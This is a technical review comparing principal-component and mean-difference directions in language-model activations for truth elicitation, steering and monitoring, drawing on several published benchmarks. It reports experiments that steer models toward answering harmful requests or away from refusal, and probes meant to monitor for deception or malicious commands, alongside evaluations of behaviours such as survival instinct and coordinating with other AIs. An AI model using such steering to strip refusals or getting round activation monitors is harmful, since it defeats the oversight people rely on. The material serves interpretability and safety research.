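These experiments prove that PC1 can miss truth when the model represents it, but they don't measure how often that happens. The planted features were in every prompt, split the data exactly in half and had no relation to the right answer, which gave them as much variance as possible. They were also in the pairs from which the methods learned their directions. Zou and colleagues instead extracted LAT directions from ordinary prompts and then tested them on prompts in which the user suggested an answer. With the suggestions, LAT's accuracy fell by a smaller percentage than the accuracy of the model's own answers. Learning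 a direction from clean pairs may therefore protect it from some distractions that PC1 would have picked up if they had been in those pairs.

### Distractions in natural data

Farquhar and colleagues ran one experiment without a planted feature, using TruthfulQA. PCA with Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The instructions did not change which answers were true, so they must have changed how prominent truth was in the activations. The prompt's effects were less systematic on the other two models.

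Researchers still use yes/no pairs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, builds new measures on CCS. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the planted-feature tests most directly, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They applied PCA, CCS and several other methods to Llama 3.1, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. Like Burns and colleagues, they centred the "Yes" and "No" activations separately and used test labels to choose the better of the two signs.

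For each mathematics problem, the experimenters showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was better. They also planted one of three features at random. Adding a statement that a professor agreed with one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the effect seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the planted feature.

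They also used two datasets in which the competing features occurred naturally. The first, LIAR, consists of political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, most methods' answers still matched leaning better, including those from PC1 alone. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined the first 128 or 256 principal components, which suggests that later components held some information about accuracy. Some of the failure may be due to a lack of knowledge, since political fact-checking is hard for a model of this size.

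The second dataset consists of comments on news sites. When the methods were used to detect whether a comment was sexually explicit, the outputs of nearly all of them matched its toxicity about as well as they matched its explicitness, or better. This test is closer to what a user of PC1 would face than the tests with "Banana" and "Shed", because nobody planted the toxicity as a distraction.

In principle, centring each group of prompts separately could remove a planted feature. Within the "Banana" group the term c w is constant, so subtracting the group's average difference removes it. Cluster-Norm, proposed by Laurito and colleagues (2024), finds such groups automatically by clustering the activations. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the prompts with the professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve either PCA or CCS, possibly because the clusters did not match the professor's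 opinions.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of true and false examples. When all the solutions in the training set were correct, PCA and CCS did much worse than with a balanced set, as the factor 4p(1 − p) predicts. When all were incorrect, both did at least as well as with a balanced set, which the factor does not predict if s is the actual truth value. Perhaps s instead depends on whether the model represents a solution as correct. An 8-billion-parameter model may represent nearly all correct solutions as correct, but also many of the incorrect ones, so the signs would still vary in the all-incorrect set.

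A second test of class balance involved classifying sequences of computer commands as safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. Such imbalance is common in monitoring, where most examples are harmless.

### Confounds that also mislead the mean

Alice's opinion was random, so it would have cancelled out in a mean difference computed with truth labels. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this mean difference. Their regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, but they report its accuracy on the examples used to fit it, which tends to overstate accuracy on new examples when each activation has thousands of coordinates.

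The cancellation depends on Alice being right exactly half the time. Suppose instead that she is right on a share f of the questions. Once the differences run from false to true, they contain +c w when she is right and −c w when she is wrong, and the mean tends to

a v + (2f − 1) c w.

Adding more pairs does not reduce this kind of confound. The table gives the angle between each estimate and the truth direction v for a = 2 and c = 3, assuming that the two directions are orthogonal, the answers are balanced and there is no other nuisance.

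| Alice is right | Mean with labels | Centred PC1 without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0° | 90° |
| 60% | 17° | 77° |
| 75% | 37° | 65° |
| 90% | 50° | 59° |
| 100% | 56° | 56° |

The mean is closer than PC1 to the truth direction except when Alice is always right, in which case both methods give the same wrong answer. Confounds in real data are more likely to resemble the lower rows than the first one, because experts are usually right more than half the time and true statements may differ from false ones in length or familiarity. In such cases, a high cosine between PC1 and the mean doesn't show that either is accurate, because the confound itself makes them similar.

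Even the answer word can become a confound. In the first example, truth had a strength of 2 and the answer word a strength of 5. If 60% of the correct answers are yes, reversing the differences for the other 40% leaves a fifth of the answer word's strength in the mean, which becomes (2, 1), 27 degrees from the truth direction. Centring the differences before reversing any of them avoids this. The mean is then (1.92, 0), which points in the truth direction and is only 4% too short.

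The researcher can balance out a known confound in a similar way. They compute one mean for the questions on which Alice is right and another for those on which she is wrong, then average the two with equal weight, so that +c w and −c w cancel. This adds noise, because the smaller group counts as much as the larger. If Alice is right 90% of the time, the noise variance is about 2.8 times that of the ordinary mean. If she is always right, the second group is empty, and the researcher has to write new pairs in which she is wrong.

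## Comparisons on matched contrast pairs

When the labels are reliable and the pairs contain no deliberately added distraction, researchers can compute the mean difference and PC1 from the same pairs and test which works better in the model. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, made the most direct comparison, and the mean difference performed much better. In two other comparisons, which used pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios, the methods performed much more similarly. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the variant of PC1, the length of the vectors and the kind of pair used.

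### Seven behaviours in a chat model

Im and Li took their set-up from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) steers a model with the mean difference in activations between paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, with two possible answers, A and B. The positive prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the negative prompt ends with the other letter.

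Im and Li computed four vectors from the activations at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model: the mean difference, PC1 of the differences, PC1 of the individual activations, and the weights of a classifier trained to tell positive from negative activations. They used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector, and measured the average probability the steered model gave to the target answer on test questions. They did the same with negative multipliers, which should lower that probability.

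Each cell in the table gives the probability after adding the vector, followed by the probability after subtracting it. One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the player's decision.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | PC1 of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9 / 13.9 | 46.7 / 24.3 | 41.7 / 21.3 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7 / 24.3 | 64.3 / 51.5 | 79.5 / 37.1 |
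| One-boxing | 65.1 / 31.9 | 50.8 / 41.3 | 54.0 / 36.8 |
| Refusal | 87.5 / 23.3 | 64.5 / 63.0 | 79.2 / 48.7 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 14.4 | 36.2 / 32.6 | 40.3 / 17.6 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 / 22.1 | 54.5 / 33.7 | 43.1 / 34.5 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 / 28.2 | 53.7 / 44.2 | 55.8 / 35.9 |

The mean difference had the strongest effect in both directions on every behaviour. The gap between adding and subtracting a direction averaged 49 percentage points for the mean difference, 23 for the classifier and 11 for PC1. For refusal, PC1's gap was only 1.4 points.

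Im and Li's test sets were small. They appear to have had 50 questions per behaviour, since every reported accuracy is an even percentage and Panickssery and colleagues used 50. On survival instinct and wealth seeking, the mean's accuracy was 6 points higher than PC1's, a difference of three questions out of 50. But chance is unlikely to explain the mean's lead, because it appears in all seven behaviours and with both signs.

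PC1, as Im and Li computed and applied it, was clearly worse. They don't say whether they flipped any of the differences or how they chose PC1's sign. Their formula takes PC1 of the positive-minus-negative differences and contains no flips, which suggests they used the variant in which centring removes the average shift. The answer letters and the length of the vector could also have caused the worse result.

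### The answer letters

These pairs contain the same nuisance as Braun's multiple-choice questions: the difference between the two answer letters, with a sign that depends on which letter is the target. Let ℓ be the direction from B to A, with length 1, and let s be +1 when the target answer is A and −1 when it is B. Then

d = a v + s b ℓ + e

where a is the concept strength, b is the strength of the letter and e is the remaining nuisance. If each letter is the target half the time, the letter cancels in the mean, which tends to E[a] v. The matrices for PCA are

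without centring: E[a²] vvᵀ + b² ℓℓᵀ + S
centred, no flips: Var(a) vvᵀ + b² ℓℓᵀ + S.

If v and ℓ are at right angles and S is small, uncentred PC1 becomes the letter direction once b exceeds the typical concept strength. With centring and no flips, b only has to exceed the standard deviation of the concept strength, a much lower threshold.

When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations on their leading principal components, the points always separated by letter. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model this separation emerged abruptly at layer 10. Layer 13 should therefore contain both kinds of variation, but these plots don't show which is larger.

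Im and Li's plot for corrigibility suggests that the behaviour was not the larger source of variation. For each method, the horizontal axis shows the activations' projection onto the steering vector, and the vertical axis shows their projection onto the strongest remaining component. With the mean difference and the classifier, positive and negative activations separated horizontally. With either version of PC1, they differed instead along a direction nearly at right angles to the vector. If that direction is the plot's vertical axis, the behaviour was the second-largest source of variation, after the one PC1 captured. The letter is the most likely candidate for the largest source, but Im and Li did not colour the points by letter, which would have confirmed or ruled it out.

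The letter could also explain why the two versions of PC1 gave such similar results. When Im and Li added them, PC1 of the differences and PC1 of the individual activations scored within half a point of each other on all seven behaviours. Taking the difference within a pair doubles the letter's contribution instead of cancelling it, so both procedures could have returned nearly the same line. Alternatively, the two vectors may have pointed in different directions and had almost no effect. When the vectors were subtracted, their scores differed by about 11 points on coordination and corrigibility but by less than a point on the other five behaviours, which favours a mixture of these explanations.

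A vector that only makes the model more likely to choose one letter can appear to steer. If the target letters are balanced, pushing the model towards either letter moves the average probability of the target answer towards 50%. If the unsteered model gives the target 25%, validation would select a large multiplier for positive steering, because a score near 50% is an improvement, and a small one for negative steering. This would produce roughly the results PC1 gets on coordination, which are 46.7% with positive steering and 24.3% with negative steering.

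A researcher who knows the target letters can remove this nuisance before applying PCA. The average difference is E[a] v + bℓ over questions with target A and E[a] v − bℓ over questions with target B, so half the difference between these averages is bℓ. Subtracting s times bℓ from each paired difference leaves the concept and the other nuisance, and uncentred PC1 then has a fair chance of finding the concept. Im and Li did not try this, so their experiment compares the mean with PC1 on pairs whose format is particularly bad for PC1.

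### Unequal lengths

The multiplier had the same range for every method, but the vectors had different lengths. Im and Li left the mean difference at its natural length and scaled PC1 to length 1. PC1 could therefore shift an activation by at most 3, whereas the mean could shift it by up to three times the average distance between the members of a pair. If that distance were 4, for example, the largest shift from the mean would be 12.

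Im and Li gave the classifier's vector a length equal to the standard deviation of the activations along it. They noted that it pointed in much the same direction as the mean but was much shorter, and attributed its weaker effect to that. The same could be true of PC1. Length can't explain the corrigibility plot, though, because rescaling an axis doesn't change whether two groups of points overlap. PC1's direction was therefore wrong for corrigibility, but the published results don't show whether its direction was also poor for the other behaviours or the steering was too weak.

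The problem is worse in their second experiment, on free-form answers. They formed pairs by appending a full response to each question, read the activation at the last token, and steered with multipliers of +1 and −1. They did not tune the multipliers, so PC1 always had length 1. GPT-4 rated the answers for the target behaviour on a scale up to 10. The figures below are the rating after adding the vector minus the rating after subtracting it.

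| Behaviour | Mean difference | PC1 of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 2.28 | −0.16 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 2.66 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Self-awareness | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival instinct | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.52 |

The classifier beat the mean by a large margin on corrigibility, and also beat it on survival instinct and wealth seeking. PC1 had almost no effect on any behavior tested. These pairs do not end in an answer letter, so the letter cannot explain these results.

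The individual ratings suggest that the length of the PC1 vector explains its weak effect. The model scored 4.54 for refusal after PC1 was added and 4.58 after it was subtracted. In a similar test of the 7-billion-parameter model, Panickssery and colleagues recorded 4.62 without steering. For coordination, PC1 gave 0.24 and 0.20, compared with their unsteered 0.26. On these two behaviours, the model seems to have answered as if unsteered. The comparison is rough because the two experiments rated at least some behaviours differently. Unsteered corrigibility was 2.82 in Panickssery and colleagues' test, while Im and Li's PC1 gave more than 5 with either sign.

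The refusal ratings also weaken the mean difference's apparent advantage. Adding it raised refusal from the unsteered 4.62 to 10, but subtracting it also raised refusal, to 9.6, so the vector was not controlling refusal. It may have been long enough to disrupt the answers, which GPT-4 could then have rated as failures to respond. Although the 0.4 difference between the two ratings is the largest in its row, it does not show that the vector steers well.

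### The missing baseline

Im and Li give no scores for the unsteered model on the multiple-choice questions, so the improvement due to each vector is unknown. A higher score after steering doesn't always mean a larger improvement. Panickssery and colleagues report that adding the mean difference raised the probability the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the target answer from 0.78 to 0.86 for refusal and from 0.22 to 0.39 for coordination. Refusal had the higher final score, but its improvement was about half as large.

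Im and Li also measured the change in the target answer's probability on only those questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. The mean difference lowered the probability by 44 points for corrigibility, 34 for refusal and 53 for survival instinct, while PC1 changed it by −1, −8 and +6 points respectively. Im and Li take this as a sign that a vector that moves negative examples towards positive ones may be harmful when the example is already positive.

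But these figures do not fit the main results. Let c be the share of questions on which the unsteered model preferred the target. A drop of 44.4 points leaves at most 55.6% on those questions, and the others can reach at most 100%, so the overall average is at most

100 − 44.4c.

The overall average for corrigibility was 85.7%, which requires c to be at most 32%. The same calculation for refusal gives at most 37%. PC1's accuracy on refusal was 64% whether the vector was added or subtracted, so this nearly inert vector would have had to raise accuracy by at least 27 points in both cases. Im and Li more likely used different multipliers or test questions for the two analyses. Either way, the harm they report from the mean difference may not apply to the settings in which that method scored best.

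### What the squared-error theorem implies

Im and Li explain the mean's success with a theorem. They define the ideal steering vector as the w that minimises the average squared distance between each steered negative activation and its positive partner, and prove that w must be the mean difference. This follows from the mean's least-squares property, by which any other w raises the error by its squared distance from the mean, whatever the vectors represent. The theorem would make the mean the best steering vector only if a smaller squared error always meant a larger effect on behaviour. That may not hold, because squared error counts every coordinate equally, whereas the model's output may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others.

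Suppose the mean difference is (4, 3) and the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate. The vector (5, 0) has the same length and a 25% larger effect, but its squared error is higher by 10. The second coordinate could be a constant artefact of the prompts, which stays in the mean because removing it would increase the error. In the free-form results, the classifier likewise steered three behaviours better than the mean, despite having a higher squared error by definition.

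The theorem also favours the mean by its choice of problem. For a unit vector u with the best possible multiplier, the squared error exceeds the minimum by

‖E[d]‖² (1 − cos² φ)

where φ is the angle between u and the mean difference. Ranking directions by this criterion amounts to ranking them by their similarity to the mean. It can't provide independent evidence that the mean is right.

To show that PC1 fails, Im and Li also describe an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*. The mean difference then recovers v\* exactly. They say PC1 is undefined because the differences do not vary, which is true of centred PCA if the signs of the differences are not flipped. With LAT's alternating signs and an even number of pairs, however, the differences average to zero, so centring removes nothing and PC1 is v\*/‖v\*‖, up to sign.

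The eigenvalue of PC1 also gives the missing length. It is the variance along PC1, which equals ‖v\*‖², so multiplying PC1 by the standard deviation of the projections gives v\* or −v\*, and one label fixes the sign. In real data, nuisance variance along PC1 would make this length somewhat too large, but it is a better starting point for steering than a length of 1. An experiment that scaled PC1 this way, or simply to the length of the mean, would answer the question that Im and Li's comparison leaves open.

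### Pleasant and unpleasant scenarios

The results look quite different for utility, meaning how pleasant a person would find a described situation. Zou and colleagues compared several utility directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. They tested how well each direction tracked utility, how far adding it changed the model's output, and how much information about utility remained after removing the direction. The mean difference performed best overall, and PCA also performed well.

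*evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* describes a second study of the same kind of data, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model. It distinguishes PCA of the individual activations from PCA of the differences, which researchers often call by the same name. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the LAT paper, mentored the researchers, so the study is not a fully independent replication. They placed each scenario in a template prompting the model to consider the amount of happiness. They then split about 13,700 training examples in half, found the directions on one half, and tested them on about 4,800 other examples.

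The classification task was too easy to show a difference between the mean and PC1. Logistic regression reached about 83% accuracy, but the vector for "Love" minus the vector for "Hate", which needs no training data, reached about 78%. Random directions reached about 60% once the researchers had chosen the correct sign for each. At layer 15, all the directions except the one from logistic regression had high cosine similarity with one another.

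To test steering, the researchers scaled every direction to half the length of the mean difference, so that unequal lengths would not skew the comparison. They cut 500 scenarios short, had the model continue each one with the vector added and with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Most methods could steer the model, with the best results in the middle layers. Logistic regression steered significantly worse than the others in later layers, even though it had been the best at classifying the examples. The researchers suspect that it relied on correlations that help classify these examples but have no effect on what the model writes.

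In the third and most demanding test, the researchers removed each direction from the activations by projecting them onto the hyperplane orthogonal to it, then trained a new classifier on the other half of the training data. If the direction contained all the linearly accessible information about utility, the classifier should have done no better than chance. Its accuracy fell close to chance only for the mean difference and PC1 of the differences. PC1 of the individual activations performed poorly, since removing it lowered the new classifier's accuracy on test data but not on the data it was trained on.

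Removal is much stricter than steering because of how each depends on the angle φ between a direction and the mean difference. If steering depends on the component along the mean difference, its effect is proportional to cos φ. Removing the direction leaves a shift between the classes proportional to sin φ.

| Cosine with the mean | Steering effect retained | Shift left after removal |
|---|---|---|
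| 0.99 | 99% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 60% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the mean difference steers almost as well as the mean difference itself, but removing it leaves nearly a third of the shift for a new classifier to find. PC1 of the differences passed this removal test, which is therefore good evidence that it was very close to the mean difference. The test favours the mean difference, because removing it makes the class averages equal, and no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess on those data. The post cites this guarantee from the literature on concept erasure. On separate training data, accuracy stayed somewhat above 50% even after the mean difference was removed.

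Several features of these data helped PC1. The scenarios in a pair often share most of their wording, so subtraction removes much of the context that PCA of individual activations retains. The more pleasant scenario comes first in some pairs and second in others, and the post mentions ordering the differences by label only for the mean. PCA may well have run on differences with mixed signs, and centring would then have kept most of the shift.

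The utility comparison also used far more pairs than LAT normally does. With about 6,850 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, the earlier ratio g falls from 32 to 0.6. In the isotropic model with r = 8, ignoring the labels halves PC1's squared cosine with 128 pairs but reduces it by only 1% with 6,850. So the close agreement on utility does not show that PC1 would match the mean on a small set of pairs, even for the same concept.

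The mean difference and PCA may also agree closely on sentiment, which is close in meaning to utility and could easily be the largest difference between a glowing review and a hostile one. Panickssery and colleagues justify their choice of the mean difference partly by citing *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that it gives vectors similar to those from PCA. They don't mention which form of PCA this was or how similar the vectors were. They then applied the mean difference to multiple-choice pairs, which end in an answer letter. Im and Li later found that the two methods differed widely on such pairs, so similarity on sentiment did not reliably predict similarity there.

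### PC1 against trained detectors

For detection, a researcher with labels can train a classifier instead of averaging, so PC1 can also be compared with trained classifiers. Beaglehole and colleagues compared LAT with several of them at detecting hallucinations, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The later version of their paper, "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", is the one that describes PCA with a random sign for each pair. Their own method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), is a nonlinear classifier that also learns which directions in the activations matter most to its predictions.

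The table gives accuracy for LAT and for classifiers that used the best single layer. HaluEval and FAVA are hallucination benchmarks. For the middle column, the researchers applied directions learned on HaluEval's question-answering examples to its more general ones.

| Detector | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, transfer | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
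| RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| LAT | 77.3% | 80.1% | 54.5% |

On examples like those used for training, LAT scored at least 14 points below every classifier. On FAVA, the unsteered model scored 54.3% when asked to judge the texts, even though it identified no hallucinations correctly. Calling every text accurate would therefore probably do about as well as LAT.

LAT did better in the transfer tests, where it scored 2 points below RFM but above both linear classifiers. PC1 has less freedom to fit the details of the question-answering set, which may have helped it on other text. However, logistic regression's poor score could be partly due to a badly placed threshold. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.24, against 0.63 for LAT, so it missed most of the hallucinations. AUROC would have shown whether its ranking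 was also worse than LAT's.

These results show how much worse PC1 performs than trained classifiers when labels are plentiful, but not how much of that gap the mean difference would close. Besides using the labels, the classifiers adjust for the covariance of the activations, which neither the mean difference nor PC1 does. The labelled regression that Burns and colleagues used as a ceiling for yes/no pairs has the same problem.

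### When the method of steering changes too

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *SteeringSafety*, using 17 datasets that cover harmfulness, bias, hallucination and other aspects of safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured both the intended effect and the side effects. They conclude that DIM and ACE, which remove the mean difference from the activations, generally do best on harmfulness and bias, while PCA and LAT are promising for hallucination in some models.

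For harmfulness, where the experimenters tried to make models answer harmful requests, the estimate of the direction is not the main reason for the gap. Three of the five methods use the mean difference. DIM and ACE remove it (ACE also adds back a fixed offset), and CAA adds a multiple of it. The figures are the intended effect divided by the size of the side effects. Siu and colleagues have no figure for DIM on Gemma because every candidate direction changed the model's responses to harmless prompts too much.

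| Method | Direction | Operation | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Mean difference | Removal | none | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| ACE | Mean difference | Removal | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| CAA | Mean difference | Addition | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| PCA | PC1 of activations | Addition | −0.25 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| LAT | PC1 of random-pair differences | Addition | −0.73 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

CAA uses the mean difference and scores about the same as PCA. Removal worked, but addition failed for every direction the experimenters tried. If they had tested only DIM and PCA, the results would have looked like strong evidence for the mean.

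CAA and PCA are the fairest pair to compare, because both add a unit vector at a single layer, multiplied by a whole number from −3 to 3 that the experimenters chose on validation data. Allowing negative coefficients also lets the search correct a wrong sign. Across harmfulness, hallucination and bias in five models, including two smaller versions of Qwen, PCA had the better ratio in 10 of 15 cases. This does little to show that PC1 is the better direction, because CAA took its direction from multiple-choice versions of the prompts and steered only the tokens after the instruction, whereas PCA used the original prompts and steered every token. Limiting the added vector's length to 3 may also have weakened both methods, as it may have weakened PC1 in Im and Li's experiment.

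On one task, which aimed to reduce unsupported claims about the world, PCA and CAA both improved Llama's accuracy by about 50% relative to its baseline. The PCA vector also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while the CAA vector increased them, a difference that testing only the target behaviour would not have shown.

Comparing the two PCA methods is another check on how much choices other than the way the direction is computed matter. Siu and colleagues' version of LAT pairs examples at random without looking at their labels, as does AxBench, a much larger benchmark of steering methods. Differences between random pairs have the same PC1 as the raw activations, apart from sampling error and any scaling, so if PCA and LAT start from the same activations, they should find nearly the same line. Yet their ratios were 1.71 and 0.19 for hallucination in Llama, and 1.77 and 7.05 for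 bias in Gemma. LAT used its own prompt template and steered at a series of layers instead of one. Those two choices changed the results more than switching from the mean to PC1 did in most of the comparisons between CAA and PCA.

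## A large benchmark with randomly paired examples

An earlier and much larger test used the same random pairing as Siu and colleagues' version of LAT. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding directions for 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They read activations at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it.

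The concepts come from descriptions of the directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labeled data and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Language models then describe what each direction seems to represent, such as error messages about system calls and file operations.

The benchmark tests detection and steering. For detection, each method scores new texts for the concept, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate positive from negative texts. For steering, the experimenters add the vector while the model answers instructions. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

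The table gives averages over the four layers. The linear probe is a classifier trained on the labels, and ReFT-r1 is trained to find one direction per concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference beat LAT and PCA on both tests. Its AUROC also varied less across the four layers, from 0.921 to 0.955, while LAT's ranged from 0.572 to 0.809.

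None of these simple vectors steered well, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two qualities has an overall score of 1.5. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and all the others scored zero, prompting would have succeeded 60% of the time, the mean difference 16% and LAT 8%.

The mean's lead in steering depends on the layer, according to the per-layer scores in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository. At the two models' earlier layers, the mean scored 0.297 and 0.322, about two and a half times as much as LAT. At the later layers, it scored 0.178 and 0.158, while LAT scored 0.130 and 0.134. LAT, PCA and the probe all scored close to 0.1 at every layer, so their vectors may have had little useful effect at any of them. If so, the small differences among their scores are not very informative.

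### Detection when the concept is rare

Half the texts in the main detection test expressed the concept. In monitoring, a concept such as deception might appear in 1% of texts or fewer. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with about 100 negative texts for each positive one. They measured F1, which, unlike AUROC, falls when many of the flagged texts are false positives.

| Model and layer | LAT, balanced | LAT, 1% positive | Mean, balanced | Mean, 1% positive |
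|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.778 | 0.183 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.825 | 0.342 | 0.926 | 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.700 | 0.074 | 0.921 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.784 | 0.270 | 0.901 | 0.731 |

LAT's F1 scores on balanced data look better than they are, because labeling every text positive already gives 0.667. A score of 0.700 is only slightly higher. When 1% of the texts are positive, labeling them all positive gives an F1 of only 0.02.

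F1 falls because more negative texts produce more false alarms. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the positive texts and also flags 5% of the negative ones. On balanced data, 94% of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.86. With 100 negatives for each positive, only 14% of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.24, although its AUROC has not changed. The mean difference must have had a much lower false-alarm rate to keep an F1 above 0.7.

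Here the directions stay the same and only the mix of test texts changes. Canavan and colleagues found a different problem, in which a shortage of one class in the training data changed the direction. A researcher who plans to use PC1 as a monitor could face both problems at once.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The mean difference and the linear probe were almost equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. The probe was far better than LAT at detection but slightly worse at steering. A direction's detection AUROC is therefore a poor predictor of how well it steers.

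The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept shifts activations. Suppose the first of two coordinates contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise, so the best detector is (1, −1). But the concept shifts activations only along (1, 0), so steering with the detector would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. With thousands of coordinates, a classifier can use many such correlations, and its weights can point in a very different direction from the shift that the concept produces.

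Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the same reasoning to SAEs. An SAE has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activation. They use the writing weights as the feature's direction, because the detecting weights may reflect things other than the feature.

The way the benchmark's texts were made could also help detection more than steering. Different writers produced the positive and negative training texts, in response to different instructions. Any consistent difference in style becomes part of the mean difference, and a probe can learn it too. If the test texts differ in the same way, that style difference raises AUROC, but adding it to a model's activations would not make the model talk about the concept. Some of the mean difference's AUROC of 0.942 may therefore come from differences between writers.

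### What random pairing takes away

In this benchmark, LAT uses neither matched pairs nor orientation labels, so it finds roughly the first principal component of the raw activations. Wu and colleagues computed the components with scikit-learn's *PCA*, which centres its input, but centring has little effect on differences between randomly paired examples.

The mean difference's AUROC of 0.942 gives a rough idea of how much harder this made the task for PC1. If scores are normally distributed, this AUROC means that positive and negative texts are 2.2 standard deviations apart along the mean difference. With the variance within each class along that line scaled to 1, the squared gap is 4.9. If a nuisance direction at right angles to that line has variance λ, the matrices derived earlier for random pairs give the value of λ above which PC1 becomes the nuisance direction.

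| Differences used for PCA | Variance along the concept | Variance along the nuisance | Nuisance wins when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of positive texts only | 2 | 2λ | 1 |
| Random pairs from all texts, no labels | 4.5 | 2λ | 2.2 |
| Random positive–negative pairs, half flipped | 6.9 | 2λ | 3.5 |
| Matched pairs with correlation 0.9, half flipped | 5.1 | 0.2λ | 26 |

With random pairs and no labels, a nuisance direction needs little more than twice the within-class variance along the concept direction to become PC1. Some direction almost certainly has that much variance, because texts that answer many different instructions vary in topic, format and length. Using the labels would have raised the threshold to only 3.5 times the within-class variance along the concept direction. Using labels and matched pairs would have raised it to about 26 times that variance, if the two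 members of a pair shared 90% of their variation.

The benchmark is good evidence against running PCA on unsorted texts when labels are available. It is much weaker evidence about PC1 of matched contrast pairs, which Im and Li tested directly. The lack of matching hurts the mean difference far less than it hurts PC1.

It is unclear whether Wu and colleagues drew LAT's random pairs from all the texts or only from the positive ones. If they used only the positive texts, the top row of the table applies, and PCA can find the concept only through differences in how strongly those texts express it. They report in a footnote that using the positive texts and using all of them made no significant difference, and they cite Appendix F as evidence, but that appendix contains only experiments on SAEs.

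If the footnote is right, including negative texts added too little variance along the concept direction to change PC1 much. That would fit the second row of the table, with nuisance directions well above the threshold for most concepts. It would also mean that LAT's lead over PCA (0.712 against 0.652) came from something other than the choice of texts. Either scaling the differences or setting the signs differently could have produced a gap that large.

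### How much wrong signs could explain

Random pairs do not indicate which end of PC1 is positive. The benchmark's definition of LAT specifies the pairing and the PCA but not how to choose the sign. If a direction has an AUROC of A with the right sign, reversing the sign changes it to 1 − A, so a few reversed concepts could lower the average a good deal.

Let w be the share of concepts with the wrong sign, and assume that sign errors are unrelated to how well PC1 separates the texts. The average AUROC is then

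(1 − w)A + w(1 − A).

If LAT's directions separated the texts as well as the mean difference did (A = 0.942), apart from their signs, about 26% of the signs would have to be wrong to give LAT's average of 0.712. For PCA the figure is 33%. Random signs would give an average close to 0.5 over 500 concepts, however good the directions were, so LAT's signs must have been right more often than not, at least where the sign mattered.

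Sign errors may be correlated across concepts. If the same nuisance direction, such as text length, is PC1 for many concepts, software with a fixed sign convention may give it the same sign each time. One layer could then have mostly right signs and another mostly wrong ones, which might explain some of LAT's variation across layers.

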